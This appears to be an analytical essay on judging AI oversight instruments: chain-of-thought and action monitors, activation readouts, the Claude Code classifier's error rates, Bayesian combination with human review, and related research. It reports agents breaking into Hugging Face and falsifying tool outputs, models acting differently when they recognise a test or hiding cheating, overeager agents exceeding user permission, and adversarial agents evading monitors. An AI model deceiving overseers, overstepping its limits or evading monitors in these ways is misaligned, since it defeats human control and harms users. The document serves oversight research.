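1. What quantity does the instrument measure? A test suite measures whether a program passes the tests, which is a little different from whether it works.
2. How well does it do on cases like yours? A hit rate or false-alarm rate applies only to cases similar to those in the test.
3. What does it leave out? Some actions may never reach the instrument, and others may reach it without the context needed to judge them.
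4. Can it fail together with the watched system? A monitor built from the same model may have the same blind spots.
5. Did developers train the watched system against it? If training penalizes whatever the instrument flags, the system may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behavior.
6. Does its failure show? A monitor that has stopped running can look exactly like one that has found nothing wrong.

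In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the companies' monitors, including that they cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they are themselves trustworthy.

### Test suites and evaluations

Anyone who can read a test suite's checks knows what they measure, and the results don't depend on how persuasively the AI describes its work. But the checks don't cover what nobody thought to test, which is why they missed the silent defects in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment.

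If a configuration error makes a test suite skip half its tests, the report may still show zero failures. Checking how many tests ran will catch this fault. A more general check is to put a known bug into the code from time to time and see whether any test fails.

An evaluation's results depend on which situations its designers chose. For example, OpenAI's evaluations did not measure flattery when the company released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

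An evaluation can also become too easy. If a model already solves 48 of 50 tasks, a much better model can solve only two more. The independent evaluator METR found this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous work. With those evaluations near the top of their range, people's impressions became part of the evidence again. METR discusses a survey that asked Anthropic staff whether the model might soon stand in for an entry-level researcher.

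A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A good evaluation result is then evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested, so an overseer who needs to know how it behaves in ordinary use has to examine its ordinary work as well.

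### Monitors that read actions or reasoning

Monitors can watch an agent's ordinary work as it happens. Some see only the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. Others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write in ordinary language before they act or answer.

An agent's reasoning can make an ambiguous action clear. For example, an agent may run the same command to delete a log file whether it is freeing disk space or removing evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed action-only monitors in practical settings, and that longer chains were typically easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

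This advantage could disappear. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehavior and that developers' decisions can weaken it. The clearest danger comes from training on the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that it will cheat on a test, and the developer penalizes it for writing that. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor will flag less cheating in either case.

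Developers might still have good reasons to train on reasoning. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps in its reasoning as well as for the final answer. This may make models safer, and the brief allows that it could be the right approach even if it makes monitoring somewhat less reliable. An overseer needs to know whether a developer has trained a model this way, because the same monitor would then deserve less trust.

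The problem also arises when a monitor runs during training and affects the model's reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company added a classifier to some of its training environments and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. That is the right kind of precaution, but a description of it is weaker evidence than a measurement of its effect.

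Monitors that read reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor's hit rate can therefore fall when a new model arrives, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

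Both kinds of monitor depend on accurate records. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and the safety organization Redwood Research later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, and that these falsifications were all easy to notice. An overseer should check whether the system being monitored can write to the records the monitor uses.

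The monitor also has to be running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the break-in, which says that the company's current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI reconstructed that timing after the event, and a company has an incentive to believe that its present safeguards would have worked. But the monitor wasn't running at the time, so the incident can't count as a failure of the monitor, and the lack of alerts beforehand was not evidence that the agents were behaving well.

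Anthropic had a longer gap. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. An attitude indicator without power would have shown its warning flag on the first flight. Somebody has to build the equivalent for AI monitors, perhaps a harmless test case that the monitor must detect every hour everywhere it is supposed to run.

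### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Even a working monitor with full visibility needs a threshold for how much evidence justifies a flag. Suppose a monitor gives each case a suspicion score from 0 to 10, and an overseer tests it on 100 bad and 100 harmless cases. With a threshold of 7, it might catch 60 bad cases and raise 5 false alarms. If the overseer lowers the threshold to 4, it might catch 85 and raise 25. The hit rate rises only because the monitor flags more cases of both kinds, not because it has become better at telling them apart.

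*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern across 22 language models tested as monitors. Each model read a task and an AI's response, which sometimes included the AI's reasoning, and classified the response as misbehavior or benign. The 3,010 samples came in pairs, with one good and one bad response to the same task, so a model could not do well just by treating certain topics as suspicious.

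The monitors missed from under 10 percent to about 70 percent of misbehavior. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54, so a straight-line trade-off accounts for roughly 29 percent (the correlation squared) of the variation among monitors. Much of the rest may be differences in ability, since many monitors did worse than some other monitor on both measures. Replacing one of those with a monitor that outperformed it would reduce both kinds of error, which changing its threshold cannot do.

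The results also varied with the type of misbehavior:

- Safety and permission violations, such as insecure code, were the easiest to detect. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for a flag, misses fell further but false alarms rose sharply.
- Sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads the AI to a wrong answer, produced many misses and few false alarms. Asking for evidence helped little, perhaps because the influence is spread through the reasoning and no single sentence reveals it.
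- Specification gaming, where the AI exploits a loophole in how someone will judge its work, fell in between, with large differences among monitors.

Some of the false alarms may come from the labels. For the question-answering part of the safety category, Yang and colleagues took pairs of answers from an older dataset in which people had marked the one they preferred, and labeled that one benign. The better of two answers to a harmful request can still be harmful, so a monitor that correctly flagged it would be counted as raising a false alarm.

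The researchers then tried to improve a small open model by training it on known misbehavior. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for new examples of insecure code fell from 59 percent to zero, with 3 percent false alarms, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86 percent. When they trained it on all categories together, it still missed 70 percent of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49 percent before any training.

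An overseer who saw only the insecure-code result would think the monitor was almost perfect, so the question about performance has to include "on cases like yours". The absolute numbers matter less now because Yang and colleagues mostly tested inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and stronger ones have since appeared. They also tested single verdicts on prepared samples, half of them bad, a much higher share than an overseer would expect in ordinary work.

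### A data sheet for the Claude Code classifier

Manufacturers of physical instruments publish data sheets that list what a device measures, how accurately and under what conditions. Few AI instruments have anything as complete, but Anthropic has published enough to assemble a data sheet for the classifier in Claude Code, the monitor that caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 paid testers did.

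According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read files, search, and edit files inside the user's project without the classifier's approval. Shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and changes outside the project go to the classifier first. It receives the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and the results its tools return.

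The classifier then works in two stages. In the first, a language model gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt. Only if it flags the action does the same model reason about it at greater length and make a final decision. The accuracy figures in this table date from March 2026:

| Question | Answer for the classifier |
|---|---|
| What quantity does it measure? | Whether an action is dangerous and goes beyond what the user authorized |
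| How well does it do? | 0.4 percent false alarms on 10,000 real actions; 17 percent misses on 52 real overeager actions; 5.7 percent misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
| What does it leave out? | Edits inside the project, Claude's explanations, and tool results |
| Can it fail together with Claude? | Yes, because it is also a Claude model, though it does not read Claude's arguments |
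| Did Anthropic train Claude against it? | Anthropic's published accounts of the classifier do not say |
| Does its failure show? | A wrong block is visible, because Claude receives a refusal with a reason; a miss is silent |

The omissions are partly deliberate. Claude might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, and a classifier that read the argument might accept it. Tool results can contain hostile instructions, such as an instruction on a web page to send passwords to a stranger. Removing this text protects the classifier but also removes evidence. If Claude cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or invented it.

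Anthropic found that also showing the classifier Claude's messages and tool results made it worse at recognizing overeager actions. Other monitors have done better when they read reasoning, but their task was different. An overeager agent is trying to help and has no bad intention to reveal, so most of what it writes justifies going ahead. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. Monitoring actions can catch a harmful command even when the model has concealed its purpose, and reading the reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a command that looks harmless.

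The two stages show the price of reducing false alarms. The quick first stage on its own wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the real actions, or about 850 of 10,000. The second stage reduced that to 0.4 percent, or about 40. Over the same two steps, misses on the 52 overeager actions rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. Put in terms of what survives the second look:

false alarms kept: 0.4 / 8.5 ≈ 5 percent

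correct flags kept: (100 − 17) / (100 − 6.6) ≈ 89 percent

The second stage cleared about 95 percent of the false alarms, but also 11 percent of the correct flags. That is a good tradeoff for someone writing ordinary software, who would soon turn off a classifier that interrupted one action in twelve. Someone whose agent can delete a hospital's records might accept the interruptions to keep those correct flags.

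The 17 percent represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 percent. The true figure could also be worse than the test suggests, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

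In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier would identify this as destructive but treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users can help by stating limits explicitly, since their messages are among the classifier's few inputs.

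The 0.4 percent may not carry over to other organizations either, because it comes from Anthropic employees. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so a company that has not configured it to trust its other servers and storage may get more false alarms. But a false alarm causes little disruption, because Claude usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

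### Why the miss rate depends on the test

Anthropic has since published more figures, and they differ widely. Anthropic reported in August 2026 on a two-week project with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In October, Remedios, Storf and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Auto Mode*, tested the Claude Code classifier and its counterpart in OpenAI's Codex against a persistent adversarial agent. Together with the earlier results, that gives these miss rates:

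| Test cases | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7 percent |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12 percent, then 7 percent after improvements |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 11 percent |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17 percent |
| Attacks by a persistent adversarial agent, on the monitors tested | Over 55 percent |

The classifier misses more well-meant but overeager actions than attempted thefts. An overeager action often resembles what the user wanted and goes only slightly too far, so the classifier has to judge how far the user's permission extends. Attempted theft is easier to catch because sending a password to an unknown address, for example, breaks a clear rule no matter who asked for it.

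The fall from 12 to 7 percent in Apollo's tests came after Anthropic gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The same upload can be routine in a private repository and a serious leak in a public one, so better reasoning could not have made up for the missing context.

To check that the improvement was general, Apollo withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. The improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If it had started at 12 percent there too, its new miss rate would be about 0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88 ≈ 7.8 percent. The reported 7 percent also includes attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the held-out result is the better guide to new attacks of the same kind. Anthropic warns against treating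 either figure as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic did not publish a new false-alarm rate, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more overall.

The much higher figure in October partly reflects what the researchers counted. Apollo's miss rate concerns individual attacks, while each of the October trials allowed an agent to continue until the monitor had blocked it 20 times. Suppose that a classifier misses 7 percent of attempts, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

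1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

With a limit of three attempts, the chance would be about 20 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, so this doesn't predict the October result, but it shows how a low miss rate per action can become a high one per campaign. An overseer worried about a persistent adversary needs to know the miss rate per campaign and to set a strict limit on repeated attempts.

A perfect score can also be uninformative. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack Claude Code. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even without safeguards, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09 percent, or about 2 in 2,160. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. The result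 is good news about the system as a whole, but it is very weak evidence that the classifier works.

### Readouts of internal activity

Monitors of actions and reasoning depend on what a model does or writes. A readout instead uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent what the model is processing at each step. The simplest readout is a probe, which is a small classifier. Developers train it to distinguish activations recorded in known good and bad cases, so it can find only what those cases contained.

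Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended method, which translates activations into sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation:

activation → description → reconstructed activation

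Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. This is a little like describing a picture over the telephone to someone who has to redraw it. If the drawing comes out right, the description must have included the important information.

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A monitor that read only the model's text could easily have missed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods, including changing the prompt and using other techniques to read activations.

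Those checks were necessary because training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true or even readable. The descriptions did become more informative during training, but they can contain invented details that look no different from real ones. A theme that recurs across many descriptions is more trustworthy than a striking sentence in one. Both parts of the translator begin as copies of the model being watched, so the instrument is less independent of that model than a gyroscope is of an inner ear.

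Henry argues that a model that behaves differently under observation would defeat testing but would not obviously defeat a readout of what it is computing. That is an advantage, provided that developers don't train the model to produce reassuring readouts. A model trained that way might change its internal activity without changing its behavior, just as it might change its written reasoning.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not test the argument. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one for mentions of activations or interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and found none. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access, interpretability tools might not have worked well. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques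 had difficulty with large models doing long, complex tasks as agents.

Developers have nevertheless begun to use readouts. In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team's caution carries weight because it builds the tools and has reason to think well of them. For now, an overseer can reasonably let an alarming readout trigger an investigation, but should not let a reassuring one cancel an alarm from another instrument.

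## Combining the two sources with numbers

An overseer who has tested both an instrument and their own impression has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each. Suppose the instrument flags an action that looks fine to the overseer. To estimate the chance that the action is harmful, the overseer also needs the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful.

### What an alert means when harm is rare

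In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the Claude Code classifier caught 83 percent of real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of ordinary ones. Assume, for illustration, that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are then harmful, and the classifier flags 83 of them. It also flags 0.4 percent of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is

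83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17 percent

The alert is strong evidence, since it raises the chance of harm from 0.1 percent to 17 percent. Many people would expect a higher figure from such an accurate instrument, which flags nearly all harmful actions and only a tiny fraction of harmless ones. But harmless actions are so common that this tiny fraction still outnumbers the harmful actions it flags.

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. It is the number of times more often a signal appears in bad cases than in harmless ones. For an alert, it is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 208. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

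odds of harm after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the alert are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are 208 to 999, which is again 17 percent. Silence has a likelihood ratio too. The classifier stays silent on 17 percent of harmful actions and 99.6 percent of harmless ones, a ratio of about 0.17. The table shows how much the meaning of both signals depends on the base rate:

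| Harmful actions before any check | Chance of harm after an alert | Chance of harm after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68 percent | 1 in 580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 percent | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 percent | 1 in 59,000 |

An overseer therefore can't learn what an alert means from the instrument's data sheet alone. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, the same monitor with the same error rates will produce mostly false alerts, and the overseer may wrongly conclude that the monitor has deteriorated.

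False alarms matter more here than misses. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Break-ins are rare among the events such software examines, so the false-alarm rate limits how useful it can be. In the classifier example, catching every harmful action would raise the chance of harm after an alert only from 17 to 20 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.1 percent would raise it to 45 percent. For the same reason, although the small number of overeager actions in Anthropic's test leaves the true hit rate uncertain, this has little effect on the estimate. A hit rate anywhere from 70 to 92 percent would put the chance of harm between 15 and 19 percent.

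### What a person's verdict adds

Suppose a person also judges each action. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, the 1,053 paid testers rejected 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and Claude Code users reject 3 percent of ordinary permission prompts. These can serve as a rough hit rate and false-alarm rate for someone clicking through prompts. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5, and an approval has one of 0.864 / 0.97, or about 0.89. For the same 100,000 actions, the two verdicts combine like this:

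| Classifier | Person | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Rejects | 11 | 12 | 48 percent |
| Alert | Approves | 72 | 388 | 16 percent |
| No alert | Rejects | 2 | 2,985 | 1 in 1,300 |
| No alert | Approves | 15 | 96,515 | 1 in 6,600 |

After an alert, a reviewer's rejection raises the chance of harm from 17 percent to about 48 percent. An approval lowers it only from 17 percent to about 16 percent, because the reviewer approves 86 percent of dangerous commands.

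The calculation assumes the two sources are independent. This means that, among harmful actions, the person is equally likely to reject those the classifier flagged and those it missed, and that the same holds among harmless actions. The calculation also combines rates from two different populations. The 13.6 percent comes from testers in a study, while the 3 percent comes from users working on their own projects. Those users may have rejected some prompts because they had changed their minds and others because the command was harmful.

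Most changes to these assumptions have little effect on the approval figure, but they can change the rejection figure substantially. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users accepted 93 percent of prompts, which implies a rejection rate of 7 percent. Using that rate, the chance of harm after an alert would be 29 percent instead of 48 if the user rejected the action, and still about 16 percent if the user approved it. Even if people never rejected a harmless action, an approval would lower the chance only to 15 percent.

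A careful reviewer would provide better evidence. If a reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful actions and rejects 10 percent of harmless ones approved an action after an alert, the chance that it was harmful would fall to about 4 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### How high the chance of harm must be to justify a block

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful. Blocking it is a mistake if it is harmless, and allowing it is a mistake if it is harmful. The expected costs are:

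expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

expected cost of allowing = p × cost of a miss

Blocking is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second. Solving for p gives the threshold:

block if p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is a 1/51 chance of harm, or about 2 percent. An action with a 17 percent chance of harm is far above it. If a wrong block counts as one unit of loss, allowing that action has an expected loss of 0.17 × 50, or 8.5, while blocking it has an expected loss of 0.83.

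With a 2 percent threshold for blocking, the judgment of the person in the table never changes whether an action should be blocked. After an alert from the classifier, the chance of harm is 16 percent if the person approves the action and 48 percent if they reject it, so it should be blocked either way. Without an alert, the chance is far below 2 percent even if they reject it. If the careful reviewer approves an action after an alert, the chance of harm is still 4 percent, which is too high to allow it. A reviewer who rejected 5 percent of harmless actions would have to catch about 91 percent of harmful ones for their approval to bring the chance below the threshold after an alert.

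The answer changes if a miss is only four times as bad as a wrong block. The threshold is then 20 percent, so an alert alone is too weak to justify a block, but an alert plus a rejection is enough. With the rough rates above, the person's verdict on a flagged action can change the decision when a miss is between about one and five times as bad as a wrong block, so the person is most useful for alerts about fairly minor harm.

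The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer derived it to decide when a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Multiplying the top and bottom by H gives H / (H + B), which has the same form as the overseer's threshold. For the overseer, H corresponds to the harm of a wrong block and B to the harm that a correct block prevents.

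Doctors have not used the model widely. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that its thresholds usually looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. Overseers may react the same way to 2 percent, since it means blocking some actions that have a 98 percent chance of being harmless. If the ratio of 1 to 50 is right, those blocks are still worth making. An overseer who finds the result absurd has reason to reconsider the ratio, since a miss may be less harmful, or a wrong block may waste more time, than they assumed.

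Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, and then count the risk of that outcome in both the probability and the benefit. An overseer could make a similar mistake with a leaked password. If "harmful" means that the password reached an outsider, p is the chance that it did, and the loss from a miss is the average damage when that happens. If "harmful" means that an outsider misused the password, p is smaller and the loss is larger. Combining the smaller p with the smaller loss would make the risk look too low. They also add a weight for decision makers who value benefits and harms differently, which matters when a delay hurts the developer and a leak hurts the customers.

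### When a second look is worth its cost

The threshold above applies when the overseer must decide with the information at hand, but often they can ask for more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for doctors who can order another test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat above the upper one, without testing in either case. Between the two, the doctor should test, because the chance that the result will change the decision is worth the test's cost and risk.

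For an overseer, the further test might be a human review. Let a wrong block cost 1 and a miss 50, as before, and let each review cost 0.1. If the reviewer's verdict settles the matter, the expected cost of sending an action to review is

0.1 + p × (1 − hit rate) × 50 + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Comparing this with the cost of allowing the action outright, and then with the cost of blocking it outright, gives the two thresholds:

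| Reviewer | Chance of harm at which a review is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Careful: catches 80 percent, rejects 10 percent of harmless actions | 0.5 to 7.3 percent |
| Habitual: catches 13.6 percent, rejects 3 percent of harmless actions | 1.90 to 1.97 percent |

The careful reviewer is useful over a fairly wide range of probabilities, but flagged actions, at 17 percent, are above it and unflagged ones, at 1 in 5,900, are below it. To use this reviewer well, an organization would need a monitor that reported a graded suspicion score, and would send the reviewer the actions with middle scores. The habitual reviewer's range is so narrow that almost no actions would fall inside it, so sending that reviewer more of them wouldn't help.

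These figures are based on the assumption that the review is final. They also leave out the time a harmful action has to spread before a reviewer sees it. Including that time would narrow both ranges.

### Whether the person and the classifier miss the same commands

The independence assumption is partly testable, because Anthropic published how often each side caught a command that the other missed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

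| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers' judgments were independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the same share they caught of all commands. That would be about 16 commands, but they caught 6. They rejected 14.6 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it let through. Chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such studies.

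The most likely explanation is that some commands looked more dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. This is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the commands that both missed.

Blocking a command whenever either the testers or the classifier flagged it would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. If the testers' 143 catches had been statistically independent of the classifier's, the figure would have been 90.5 percent. If those 143 had included all 116 of the classifier's misses, it would have been 100 percent. A second check that fails on different cases can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

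The overlap hardly changes the chance of harm implied by a human verdict after an alert. With 14.6 percent in place of 13.6, that chance is still about 16 percent after an approval and 50 percent after a rejection. The overlap matters much more when the classifier is silent, which is when a human backup would be most valuable. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.052 / 0.03, or about 1.7, so the chance of harm after it is about 1 in 3,400, instead of the 1 in 1,300 calculated without the overlap.

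Nobody has published the matching table for harmless commands. If people tend to reject the same harmless commands that the classifier flags, perhaps because those commands look alarming, a rejection after an alert is weaker evidence of harm than the earlier calculation implied. For example, if people rejected 10 percent of harmless flagged commands, the chance that a flagged command was harmful after a rejection would be 22 percent.

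How an organization combines the verdicts matters even more than the overlap. If it blocked a flagged command only when a person agreed, it would have blocked 137 dangerous commands in this study, or 13 percent, because the testers approved 800 of the ones the classifier caught. People who knew about the alert would probably have done better. Even so, letting a person dismiss the alarm is very different from adding a person as a second chance to catch a bad action, although a company could call both human oversight.

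### Formulas against experts, and the broken leg

Psychologists studied how to combine judgment with mechanical prediction long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 comparisons of experts and simple statistical formulas predicting the same outcomes, such as success in training or whether a prisoner would violate parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

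A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from medicine and psychology. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though the interview gave them more information.

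A formula can predict better than experts even when its inputs are the experts' own impressions. In one early comparison, psychiatric staff predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy, and a formula made the same predictions from rather vague impressions of the patients. The formula did much better, even though the staff also helped judge the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were. The formula's advantage seems to be consistency, as it was for the formulas that imitated individual clinicians. For an overseer, this suggests writing down an impression as a score and using a fixed rule to combine it with the instrument's reading.

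Formulas don't always outperform human judgment. In medical diagnosis, the few studies that directly compared prediction rules with doctors' judgment found that the rules were rarely better. Often the main difference was the threshold for diagnosing illness, so one missed fewer cases and the other raised fewer false alarms. An AI monitor also differs from a simple formula because it can be inconsistent and open to persuasion.

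Meehl also described when a person should override a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and then the professor's doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anybody sensible would drop the prediction, because the broken leg is certain, it nearly rules out the predicted outcome, and the equation did not include it. In the terms used above, its likelihood ratio is close to zero.

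An overseer has evidence of this kind if a monitor flags the deletion of a database and the overseer can confirm, by checking its name and contents, that it is the disposable copy they created an hour ago. The feeling that the agent has been careful all week is much weaker evidence, because a harmful action could easily follow a careful week.

People nevertheless treat weak evidence as if it were a broken leg. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl found that experts who could override a statistical prediction saw too many exceptions, so their changes did more harm than good. Every case has something unusual about it, and an unusual detail can feel decisive when it comes with a good story.

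Feedback may make the habit worse. With a 17 percent chance of harm after each alert, an overseer who dismisses every alert will be right about five times in six, and may feel skilled at spotting exceptions. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong block, one miss outweighs the benefit of five correct dismissals, but the overseer may not hear about the miss for months.

There is only weak evidence that people help most in unfamiliar situations, which the instrument wasn't designed for. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of advanced AI, cites a 2021 study that used examples unlike those an AI system had learned from. Across three difficult tasks, people working with the system did not beat the system alone.

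### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, it used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread of individual results.

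The human-AI combinations beat people alone by a fairly large margin (g = 0.64), but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). We can learn little from the first result about whether the person improves on the AI. If a company reports that its reviewers catch more with a monitor's help, it has shown only that the monitor is useful to them. To learn whether the reviewers improve on the monitor, the company also needs to know what the monitor would have caught without them.

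The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding people produced a loss (g = −0.54). One team of researchers had tested three tasks with the same interface and the same kind of participants, and two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
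|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it in the wrong cases. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both rows of the table. It implies that an overseer whose measured performance is below the instrument's should be especially wary of overruling it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

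Those experiments mostly used older AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments on generative AI, most of which weren't in the first review. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). *Confirmation bias* points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall effect in either direction. That might have been a sign that people were learning to use AI better, but the newer evidence doesn't support this.

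The second number comes from less than a tenth of the data, and studies that test the AI alone may differ from the rest. The AI agents may also have made errors in selecting papers or extracting numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, though they also ran a larger automated audit. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts how a particular overseer and monitor will do. Still, two reviews with almost no studies in common found the same pattern.

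*AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The first review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped. The newer result gives some support to leaving individual actions to a monitor and plans to a person, if the division of labor caused the better results. The studies can't establish that, because those with a division of labor may also have differed in other ways.

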